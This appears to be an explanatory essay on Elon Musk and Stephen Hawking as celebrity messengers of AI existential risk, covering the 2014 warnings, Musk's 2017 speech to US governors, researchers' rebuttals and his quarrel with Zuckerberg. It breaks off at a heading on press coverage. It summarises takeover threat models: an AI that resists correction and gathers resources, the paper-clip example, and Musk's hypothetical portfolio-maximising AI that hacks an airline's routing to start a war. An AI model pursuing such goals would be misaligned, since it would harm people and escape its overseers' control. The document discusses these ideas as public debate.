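# Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as public messengers of AI risk after 2015

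## The 2014–2015 warnings and how a messenger can affect public attention

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist who died in 2018, were for several years the best-known people to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity. Neither did research on AI. They feared an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They expected it to come from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Their warnings made headlines in 2014, and within a year people close to the field were complaining that the press followed celebrities instead of AI scientists. The complaint raises the question of whether it changes anything when a famous outsider delivers the warning, which can be studied without settling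 whether the warning is correct.

### The argument behind the warnings

The argument is much older than either man's interest in it. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander traced it to two founders of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities and at some point take control. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, explained how this might happen. A machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

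The version of the argument that reached the press in 2014 came from *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system could be extremely good at pursuing almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the system will usually do better if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops others from altering that goal. If it is also more capable than the people around it, they may be unable to correct it when its goal conflicts with their interests.

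The usual illustration is a program whose only goal is to make paper clips and which, without malice, uses up everything people value to make more of them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said in The New York Times' *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015) that such a program lacks a background structure of values. In his view, the common mistake was to think that only a conscious machine could be a threat.

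Skeptics at the time replied that nobody could see a path from the software of 2015 to human-level intelligence, let alone past it. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, also objected in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. If a very capable system need not pursue anything on its own account, the step about shared intermediate goals does not apply. Other dismissals missed the argument. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, reported that Littman, of Brown University, called it unrealistic to predict computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", but Russell's version does not involve computers waking up.

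### The first wave

On August 3, 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints both this post and a second one, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is the program that starts a computer's main system). Twitter users shared or liked the first post thousands of times, according to *Elon Musk* in The Christian Science Monitor. The Monitor's reporter remarked that such comments would be easy to dismiss as science fiction if they came from someone less prominent.

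Musk went further that October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a fairly full quotation, in which Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He then compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Kedmey (2014) put the demon in the headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported the call for regulation, but below an opening that likened Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor-hero of the Iron Man films. The image of the demon also worked against the argument, since a demon has a will and bad intentions, which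 the paper-clip program lacks.

Hawking gave his best-known warning almost as an aside, in an interview that the BBC broadcast on December 2, 2014. Someone asked about the new software he used to speak, which relied on a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. His answer was a short version of Good's argument. Hawking also said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. AFP (2014) included that concession and likened the danger to the Terminator films, in which the machines are hostile.

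The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that the two men's comments and Bostrom's book had the media "buzzing" by the end of the year. A newsletter from the University of Georgia AI Institute (2015) gave most of the credit to Musk's MIT remarks, calling him "arguably" the person who set off the flurry of articles. The newsletter's claim is an impression, but researchers have since measured the rise in attention directly.

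In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and released an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Hawking and Musk among the first signatories, along with more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The letter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It calls for research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", refers to reaping benefits while avoiding "pitfalls", and does not mention extinction. More than thirty AI researchers appear above Musk and Hawking in the institute's list. LeCun signed, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and later a critic of Bostrom, so signing the letter is not evidence that someone feared superintelligence.

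Musk then donated $10 million for a worldwide program of research grants. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as law, economics and ethics. Musk presented the gift as support for the scientists, saying he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important, according to the institute's announcement in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million by July. The car site Jalopnik reported the gift under the headline *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*, though its writer explained that the money was for safety research.

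### The complaint about celebrities

Late in January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern about superintelligence. Popular Science called him the newest member of the "A.I. Avengers", in which Musk and Gates brought the money and Hawking the intellect. It then published answers about superintelligence from people its writer considered genuine researchers and had originally contacted for a separate print story, including LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious. The magazine concluded that those who knew the field were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. All four men are on the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories to the call for safety research. Signing it was consistent with thinking superintelligence remote, but a reader who knew them only as the celebrities'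 opponents would not have learned that they and Musk had signed the same text.

In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, while prominent AI researchers had concerns of their own. She was recommending Alexander's post, which lists such researchers. Alexander had also noticed the objections change. Around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in AI risk. After Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up, people objected instead that no real expert believed in it. The three men's statements had answered the first objection but could not answer the second, because they were not AI experts themselves. Alexander chose the researchers on his list because they had made strong statements about AI risk, so the list shows that worried experts existed but is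 little evidence of how common they were.

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, later called such messengers "expanding experts". *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) defines an expanding expert as someone who carries the prestige earned in one field into another and becomes a spokesperson there. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced such statements from 2014 to 2018 as they moved from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely absent from the debate. The open letter shows that experts had spoken, but they had less success in being heard, or perhaps their views were too moderate to repeat.

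None of this affects whether the argument is sound. Etzioni also complained about the news coverage and cited a survey of researchers against Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that Bostrom's book had its impact because it explained the risk, and that Etzioni had not addressed that explanation.

### How a messenger can matter

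Participants in the 2015 quarrel conflated several concepts that this section defines separately. Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the press and the public. Belief is what people think is true about it. A person may read about killer robots every week and still consider the subject nonsense. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience judges a speaker to be, regardless of what the speaker actually knows. A messenger effect is a change in attention or belief that comes from who delivers a message when the content stays the same.

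The last condition is hard to meet. Musk's tweets differed from Russell's essays in wording, length and audience as well as in author, so their greater reach alone doesn't show a messenger effect. For Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Alexander compared texts by giving groups of readers different essays on AI risk with the identifying details removed. Isolating the messenger's effect would require putting different names on the same text.

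The theory of the social amplification of risk gives reasons to expect that who delivers a warning affects how much attention it gets. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor alarm the public while some serious ones do not. They argued that scientists, news media, opinion leaders and groups of friends strengthen or weaken the signals about risk that they pass on, and that audiences perceive a message and its source as a unit. They called their theory a "fledgling conceptual framework", and it does not predict which risks will be amplified. But they also observed that people with no direct experience of a hazard learn about it from others and from the media, and no one has direct experience of extinction by AI.

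A famous speaker can get a message covered. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of a group of Nobel laureates, whose statements are more likely to pass the filters that editors and readers use to decide what to notice. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates similarly told the interviewers for *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the main signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development gave it the potential for public impact.

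A speaker can also make people believe a message, and this depends on source credibility. Fame helps only to the extent that the audience takes it as a sign of knowledge or honesty. Kasperson and colleagues thought that prestige could make up for thin content, though perhaps only in the short run.

An issue can also become associated with the speaker's reputation. People who admire Musk may take AI risk seriously for that reason, while people who dislike him may regard it as one of his hobbies. The association lasts after the speech, so a later scandal or success in an unrelated business can still affect how people see AI risk.

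Something that helps a warning in one of these ways can hurt it in another, so a warning can gain attention while losing credibility. Editors like a vivid phrase from a celebrity, and "summoning the demon" brought the warning wide coverage. But the phrase also prompted Popular Science to ask how one builds a prison for a demon when demons do not exist. Disputes produce more stories, and a large volume of stories can make a risk seem larger to the public even when the coverage is balanced. Yet Kasperson and colleagues also expected disputes among experts to leave the public less sure of the facts and less inclined to trust official spokespeople, though they thought concern would probably grow if people already feared the hazard.

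### Two claims about Musk and Hawking

A common claim is that Musk's feuds made AI risk personal and trivial. The best-known feud, with Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, went back to a private dinner in November 2014 and became public in 2017. Personalization is news coverage that presents an issue as a story about individuals and their relations. Trivialization is coverage or speech that makes an issue seem unserious, whatever its merits. An article can be personal and still explain the argument properly.

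The comparison with Tony Stark and the Jalopnik style of joke both date from 2014, before the public feuds. Tsjeng (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, reported the BBC interview under a line about "puny meat sacks" and imagined Apple's assistant Siri harvesting the reader's grandchildren for fuel. The feuds therefore cannot have started either habit, but they may have made both worse. That claim would be stronger if later coverage focused more on the two men and less on the argument, in a more mocking tone, and if the public then took the risk less seriously. Stories that used the quarrel to explain the disagreement would count against it, as would steady or rising concern among the public and lawmakers.

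The other claim is that Hawking's death in March 2018 removed a widely trusted voice. To support it, polls or experiments would have to show that people trusted Hawking on AI in particular, and didn't only admire him as a physicist. His warnings must also have accounted for a significant share of the attention AI risk received, and attention or trust must have fallen after he died. A dip in coverage would be weak evidence, because attention to any subject rises and falls. A lasting drop in attention or trust that other speakers didn't make up for would be much stronger evidence. If newspapers kept quoting his old warnings, or AI researchers took over his role, the loss was smaller than the claim implies.

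## Musk's speech to US governors, July 2017

On July 15, 2017, Musk warned US governors about AI in the closing session of the National Governors Association (NGA) summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The NGA represents the governors of US states and territories. Musk gave an on-stage interview rather than a prepared speech. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, asked the first questions, and other governors followed. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the NGA's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017).

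Musk was invited for reasons other than AI. Rindels reports in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that Sandoval had just become the association's chair and wanted states to lead on renewable energy and transportation. Nevada had also given Tesla $1.3 billion in incentives in 2014 to build a battery factory there. An AI researcher with the same warning would probably not have been given the same hour with the governors.

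### What Musk told the governors

In the full transcript, published by The Singju Post as *The Future The World & Technology*, AI first comes up between solar power and the production of Tesla's new car. Musk had already told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and had recalled old state rules that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every automobile. His call for AI regulation was an exception to his general advice.

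Sandoval said someone had wanted him to ask whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Before turning to jobs, Musk said that he had "exposure" to the most cutting-edge AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He said he kept sounding the alarm, but "until people see robots going down the street killing people" they would not know how to react, because the danger seemed so ethereal.

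Musk did not describe the AI systems he said he had exposure to. He had helped to create OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, and Tesla was developing self-driving software, so the claim was plausible, but the governors had no way to check it. The claim mattered because it presented him as an insider, which fame alone could not do. Some coverage overstated it by quoting him as having "access" to such systems, including *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) and the NPR story that KDNK ran as *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. A second transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, also has "exposure".

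Musk argued that AI needed rules before it did any harm. Normally, he said, bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years the government sets up a regulatory agency. He said society could live with that delay for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because they harmed some people but not society as a whole. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", so regulating it after the first disaster would be too late.

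Musk then turned to Sandoval's question about jobs, saying that robots would be able to do everything better than people. He went on to speak of "the scariest problem to me". KDNK took him to mean AI, but in both transcripts the remark comes right after his comments on job losses, so he may have meant those.

Musk then argued that regulation was also needed because companies could not slow down on their own. If one company holds back while its competitor builds AI, the competitor will crush it, so they all race, and shareholders push them to go faster. A regulator could tell every company to pause, and let them proceed once it was convinced that the technology was safe. This was his best argument in Providence, because it justifies public rules even if every company is careful and well-meaning, and it applies to any serious danger from AI, with or without superintelligence.

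John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, later asked whether he had written down the line about existential risk correctly. Musk confirmed it, calling AI the biggest risk "that we face as a civilization". He then said that the most dangerous thing was "deep intelligence in the network" rather than anything physical, and that it could start a war by manipulating information.

Musk gave the example of an AI meant to maximize the value of a stock portfolio. It could buy defense stocks, bet against consumer companies and then start a war. To start the war, it might hack an airline's routing server, send a passenger plane over a war zone and tip off one side that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk had in mind the Malaysian airliner that a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not think an AI had caused that crash.

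The example works like the paper-clip story, but Musk left out the steps that would make the danger existential: how a system would acquire such abilities, why nobody could switch it off, and how a war would end civilization. A governor new to the subject would have learned that the risk was enormous, but very little about why.

### The proposal and the headlines

Musk explained what he wanted governments to do only after Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, objected. Ducey said he had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised by a proposal to regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He compared AI to natural gas, arguing that if somebody described a colorless, odorless, tasteless and explosive gas, people would say it had to be banned, and then there would be no natural gas. Ducey still did not understand what kind of rules Musk had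 in mind, beyond "slow down".

Musk said the government should set up a standard regulatory agency, whose first step would be to "gain insight" into what was going on in AI. Once the agency understood the situation, he said, it should make rules to protect public safety. He expected AI companies to complain that the industry would move to China, and answered that Boeing had not moved there to escape aviation rules. This addressed the fear that American companies would leave, but not the fear, raised by several of his critics, that Chinese companies would overtake them.

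This answered about half of Ducey's objection. Both men wanted knowledge before rules, but Musk never said what the rules might require. Some of what he said that day also did not fit with an open-minded inquiry. Earlier in the session, he had asked for a regulator that could hold up every company until it was satisfied, which would need far more power than one that gathers information. He also said in advance what the inquiry would find: "Once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid, as they should be."

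News reports did include the proposal. Higgins's Wall Street Journal report, *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, described an agency that would first gain insight and then put regulations in place. GeekWire imagined it as a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration". But the headlines and opening lines focused on civilization and robots. Rindels wrote that robots taking people's lives worried Musk more than robots taking their jobs. Musk had, however, mentioned killer robots to explain why people ignored the danger, and the danger he described in detail involved AI without a body. He shared the blame for the emphasis on robots because he chose the image, which, like the demon of 2014, was the most quotable thing he said.

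### How the governors reacted

In NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hickenlooper said that you could have heard a pin drop and that it felt like being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. He had spent more time thinking about the AI warning than about anything else he heard that weekend, and he was looking into how states could respond.

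Much of this was admiration for the speaker, which suggests a messenger effect but does not establish one. Hickenlooper accurately repeated the case for early regulation, and added that late regulation always takes something away from somebody who already has it. But he changed the message a little by describing the threat as AI turning off a city's electricity and water, which Musk had not mentioned. The meeting had opened with a session on cybersecurity, and Hickenlooper seems to have recast an unfamiliar danger as one that governors already worried about.

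Few of the other governors seem to have remembered much of the session. For its 2025 article *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, NBC News contacted nearly 20 governors who had attended. Only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia remembered the session in any detail, saying that Musk was "very, very dark" about AI and had scared a lot of the governors in the room. Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota remembered only that Musk was worried about AI. Others had found the session unremarkable. These accounts are weak evidence about the mood in 2017, because the memories were eight years old and many politicians preferred not to discuss Musk, who was by then a senior figure in the Trump administration. They do suggest that the warning made less of a lasting impression than Hickenlooper's account implies.

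In Providence, Musk also privately asked some governors for relief from state laws that stop Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, the Associated Press reported. Tesla requested a meeting with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked its sales there. The subject also came up in Musk's meetings with Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut. On stage, Musk told the governors that many rules had outlived their purpose, but he did not mention the dealership laws. Wanting fewer rules for car sales is consistent with wanting more for AI, but his private requests may have affected how far the governors who heard them trusted the rest of what he said.

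### The researchers' objections

AI researchers responded within days, mostly with irritation. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington tweeted the single word "sigh", according to Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*. François Chollet of Google tweeted that AI made a few existing threats worse, and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said Musk was being needlessly alarmist. Robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks mocked the call for regulation before an audience at MIT.

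Some critics said the takeover scenario is far-fetched, others that Musk's fame distorts the public debate, and others that Tesla's own driving software needs rules first. The coverage tended to treat these objections as one.

Musk's critics had more evidence than he did about how quickly AI would advance. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* that most of the 300 leading AI researchers he had recently surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. In Providence, Musk had cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go, as evidence of the pace of progress. Rodney Brooks thought outsiders read too much into its victories. He said in a TechCrunch interview, reprinted as *Rodney Brooks talking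 good sense about robots again* (2017), that people assumed it could do just about anything. Musk had also predicted that almost all new cars would be autonomous within ten years, which NBC News noted was not close to happening in 2025.

The futurist Martin Ford told Discover that Musk's concerns were legitimate but probably lay at least 30 to 50 years ahead. Musk argued for acting early on the grounds that governments regulate slowly and the harm would be impossible to recover from. A longer timeline makes that argument less urgent but does not refute it. Progress can also come sooner than forecast. Musk reminded the governors that people had expected computers to need another 20 years to beat the best Go player, if they ever managed it.

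Some replies missed what Musk had said. LeCun told NPR that the desire to dominate goes with testosterone and not with intelligence, but the AI in Musk's example has the goal of increasing a portfolio's value, not of dominating anyone. Chollet's tweet was closer to Musk's position than it sounded, since starting a war with false information is an existing threat that AI could make worse. Kambhampati said that a 2016 Obama administration report on AI had left out superintelligence because it was not a valid concern, but the omission would show at most what officials thought was urgent that year.

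Critics also questioned Musk's credentials. David Ha of Google tweeted that he too had access to the most cutting-edge AI and was "not impressed at all by it", as Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* reported. His reply weakens the suggestion that anybody who had seen the technology would be worried. Brooks said that people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. This was true of Musk, Hawking and Gates but not of Russell. It is a reason to give Musk's word less weight, but it doesn't weaken the argument itself. Executives from Amazon's and Toyota's robotics divisions backed Brooks at the same event, so Musk was not the only participant with a commercial interest.

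Kambhampati told Inverse that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting public discussion. Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, told Discover that Musk's "obsession" distracted people from concerns about jobs and weapons. If they were right, coverage of the speech should have reduced the attention given to the effects of existing AI.

Because Musk had made news, some coverage of his speech also gave space to other concerns about AI. In an NPR broadcast, the host called the warning "remarkably vague", and his colleague Shahani quickly turned to the few companies that hold most consumer data and the risk that Black and brown Uber drivers could lose their jobs because of passengers' ratings. The host ended by crediting Musk with giving people "a moment to have a conversation about this". Discover printed Walsh's demand for immediate rules on "stupid AI", by which he meant biased algorithms, autonomous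 weapons and the misuse of personal data.

That is only a handful of reports, and most of them set out to find critics, so we can't infer from them what the press would have covered if Musk had not spoken. There is better evidence that the press distorted the emphasis of the session itself. Morris noted that AI took up only a small part of the session, yet it dominated the headlines, and the killer robots got more attention than the proposed agency. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told Discover that she hoped a more diverse group of people would be heard on AI. A reader could accept her complaint and still think that Musk was right about the risk.

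Brooks told the audience at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." Tesla's cars were already on public roads, while superintelligence was hypothetical. Musk had told the governors that a hack of an entire fleet was among the biggest risks of autonomous vehicles. He described Tesla's encryption and a button that would let passengers take back control, but he did not ask for a rule requiring either.

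The remark about Teslas shows at most that Musk was inconsistent, because a government can regulate driving software and study advanced AI at the same time. States had already started regulating driving software, and by 2018 more than 30 had legal frameworks for autonomous vehicles, according to StateScoop's *On autonomous vehicles challenges and benefits, a new report guides governors forward*.

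Brooks made a better argument in the TechCrunch interview. He said a regulation is pointless unless it changes something in the world, and asked what behavior Musk wanted to change now. Ducey had asked much the same thing. An agency that inspected laboratories or required reports would change companies' behavior without restricting their products, but Musk never said what companies would have to disclose. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times op-ed from September 2017, Etzioni proposed regulating the tangible effects of AI systems, such as the safety of autonomous vehicles, rather than the field itself, which is shapeless and changing fast. Rules of that kind are easier to put into law, but they give little protection if Musk was right that humanity might not recover from the first serious harm.

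### The August clarification

Musk narrowed his position on Tesla's August 2 earnings call, after Zuckerberg had criticized the warning and Musk had hit back. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his comments in full. Musk said that anything that is a risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government", which he distinguished from oversight. He said the government should understand what is going on and then decide which rules are appropriate. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and he blamed "straw man, hyperbole things" that others had written.

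This was a fair account of his answer to Ducey. But in July he had also wanted regulators to make all companies pause until they were convinced that it was safe to continue. By leaving this out in August, he understated a position that his critics had exaggerated. The correction did little to change the argument. In an op-ed the following month, reprinted in The Community Voice (2017), Etzioni still opened with the plea to the governors and called Musk's view "alarmist".

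In July, Etzioni told Discover that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". But in September he proposed rules for AI systems in a national newspaper and presented them as an answer to Musk.

### What governments did

No state or federal action can be traced to the speech. Hickenlooper said he was looking into a response, but there is no sign that Colorado adopted one. Sandoval's year as chair of the National Governors Association ended with two sets of recommendations for governors, according to the association's *NGA Releases Roadmaps for Governors on Transportation and Energy Innovation* (2018). They covered self-driving cars, drones, power grids and cyber threats, and neither was about the risks of advanced AI.

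The closest thing in Congress to Musk's "insight" was the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill from December of that year. It would have created an advisory committee of 19 voting members under the Secretary of Commerce, with 540 days to report. The committee was to study competitiveness, jobs, bias and privacy, among other topics. Its remit included artificial general intelligence, which the bill defined as a "notional future" system at least as capable as a person. The bill did not mention extinction or any threat to civilization, and it gave the committee no power to regulate.

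The bill's announcement, the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017), does not mention Musk or the governors' meeting. One sponsor, Representative John Delaney, said it was time to "get proactive" on AI, which was Musk's word too, but he was talking about economic disruption and expected the overall impact to be positive. Other groups had been lobbying Congress about AI for years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties organization, had campaigned for transparent algorithms since 2015, according to EPIC's *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress* (2017). Musk may have made the subject more familiar to some members, but the bill's contents suggest other concerns. The bill did not pass, and LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after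 its referral to committee.

In September 2018 Musk told the podcast host Joe Rogan that his years of trying to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI had been futile. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) quotes him as saying "Nobody listened." He also remembered a meeting with "all 50 governors", according to Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors*, but the real number was somewhere above 30. At least one of those governors did listen and repeated his case for early regulation on national radio, but had not turned it into policy.

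## The public quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg

Eight days after Musk spoke to the governors, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called warnings like Musk's "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of AI, and for several days the press covered AI risk as a fight between two billionaires. The coverage from that week can be used to test whether Musk's feuds made the issue personal.

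### The dinner in Palo Alto

The two men had already argued about AI in private. On November 19, 2014, Zuckerberg hosted Musk for dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, a few weeks after Musk had compared AI developers to a man summoning a demon. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other Facebook executives joined them. Metz (2018) was the first to report the dinner, in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

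The Facebook group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, but failed. According to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab and was at the dinner, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so the account relies on the Facebook side, and it omits most of what either side argued. It is still some evidence that Musk was sincere, because he took the same position in private, among people who disagreed with him, as he did in public.

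Some of the press portrayed Musk and Zuckerberg as opponents before they clashed in public. In April 2017, the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagree* described them as "butting heads" over which software should be called AI.

### The exchange of July 2017

On July 23, 2017, Zuckerberg took questions in a live Facebook video. About 50 minutes in, according to Fox News, he reached one about Musk. Clifford reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg* that the viewer had seen an interview in which Musk's largest fear for the future was AI, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called this really negative and in some ways "pretty irresponsible".

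The rest of his answer was more careful. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) quotes it at length. Zuckerberg expected AI to make cars safer than human drivers, and said it was already helping doctors diagnose illnesses and choose drugs. He agreed that people need to be careful about what they build, how they build it and how others will use it. But he found the idea of slowing down "really questionable". He said anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. He added that he did not see how "in good conscience some people can do that", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*.

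Zuckerberg's criticism did not single out Musk, but a Twitter user then posted a business journal's report of the video, wrote that Zuckerberg "blasts" Musk's warnings, and tagged Musk. At 3:07 a.m. California time on July 25, Musk replied, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Nobody had yet reported the dinner, so readers could not tell which conversation he meant. Musk was the first of the two to attack the other by name, but the viewer's question and the Twitter user's summary had already connected Zuckerberg's answer to Musk.

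Another Twitter user, Lars Osborne, told Musk that he needed "very strong arguments in a well written blog piece" to win over skeptics (GeekWire, 2017). Musk replied that a movie on the subject was coming soon and linked to an article on superintelligence by the blogger Tim Urban. *AI bunfight erupts* (Kennedy, 2017) reports that he also tweeted that AI hardware and software were improving at a "double exponential" rate. Musk's speech to the governors had lacked the kind of arguments Osborne asked for, and he did not provide them in this exchange.

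That evening, Zuckerberg followed up with a Facebook post congratulating his researchers on a best-paper award (archived by Marquette University as *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award*, 2017). He wrote that he was optimistic because better basic research improves many systems at once, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, and Facebook's news feed and search. He did not mention Musk, but Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the reference to the award as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not as limited as Musk had said.

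### What they disagreed about

Musk and Zuckerberg were mostly talking about different kinds of AI. Zuckerberg's examples were driving software and diagnostic tools, which existed in some form and which he expected to improve life a great deal within five to ten years. Musk feared systems far more capable than people, and according to the World Economic Forum's article, AI leaders generally thought even human-level AI was several decades away. Both men could be right, since AI could save many lives on the roads in the 2020s and still escape human control later. AIwire's *Regulate AI?* complained that they seemed to be "talking past each other", with different kinds of AI and different dates in mind.

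Musk and Zuckerberg did disagree about whether caution means delay. Zuckerberg's remark about arguing against safer cars was unfair to Musk, whose own company was developing self-driving software. But Musk had told the governors that a regulator should be able to make every company pause, and a pause could hold up useful products, depending on what it covered. Zuckerberg's follow-up post helps his case, because if the same basic research leads to safer cars and to superintelligence, regulators cannot stop work on superintelligence without delaying safer cars, and people would die because of the delay. An agency that only studied the industry, which is all Musk asked for on August 2, would not delay either.

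Zuckerberg did not say what should happen when being careful takes time. Musk had argued in Providence that a company that slows down on its own will lose to its competitors, and a developer who agrees with Zuckerberg about being careful still faces that problem.

LeCun defended his employer in a Facebook comment quoted in City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* (2017). He wrote that researchers largely agreed about the short and medium term and their remaining disagreements were mostly philosophical. He said almost everyone he knew thought that calling for regulation because superintelligent AI might soon take over was "either crazy or hugely premature". He compared it to setting up the Federal Aviation Administration in 1870, three decades before the first controlled flights in heavier-than-air machines.

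The comparison works in one respect, because nobody in 1870 would have known what rules to write, and Musk could not say what his rules would require either. It is weaker on the danger of waiting, because it leaves out Musk's point that humanity can recover from a plane crash but perhaps not from the first AI disaster.

Much therefore depended on how soon superintelligence might arrive, and researchers' forecasts were not very reliable. Metz reports that leading researchers had expected a machine to need another decade to master Go. Two weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun said it was unlikely that such a machine existed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He said the threat had not arrived, but people should use the quiet years to prepare for it.

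By 2026 Zuckerberg wanted to build superintelligence himself. The Week's *Meta* describes a 6,500-word manifesto in which he promised "personal superintelligence" for ordinary people and named corporate control as the biggest risk of AI. By "superintelligence" he may mean something weaker than an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. But he was planning for it nine years after the quarrel, which makes it harder to argue that 2017 was much too early to prepare. His tone had changed less. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reports that in July 2026 his company, now called Meta, ran an advertisement asking people to "call us optimists" and accused competitors of promoting fear.

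### How the press covered the quarrel

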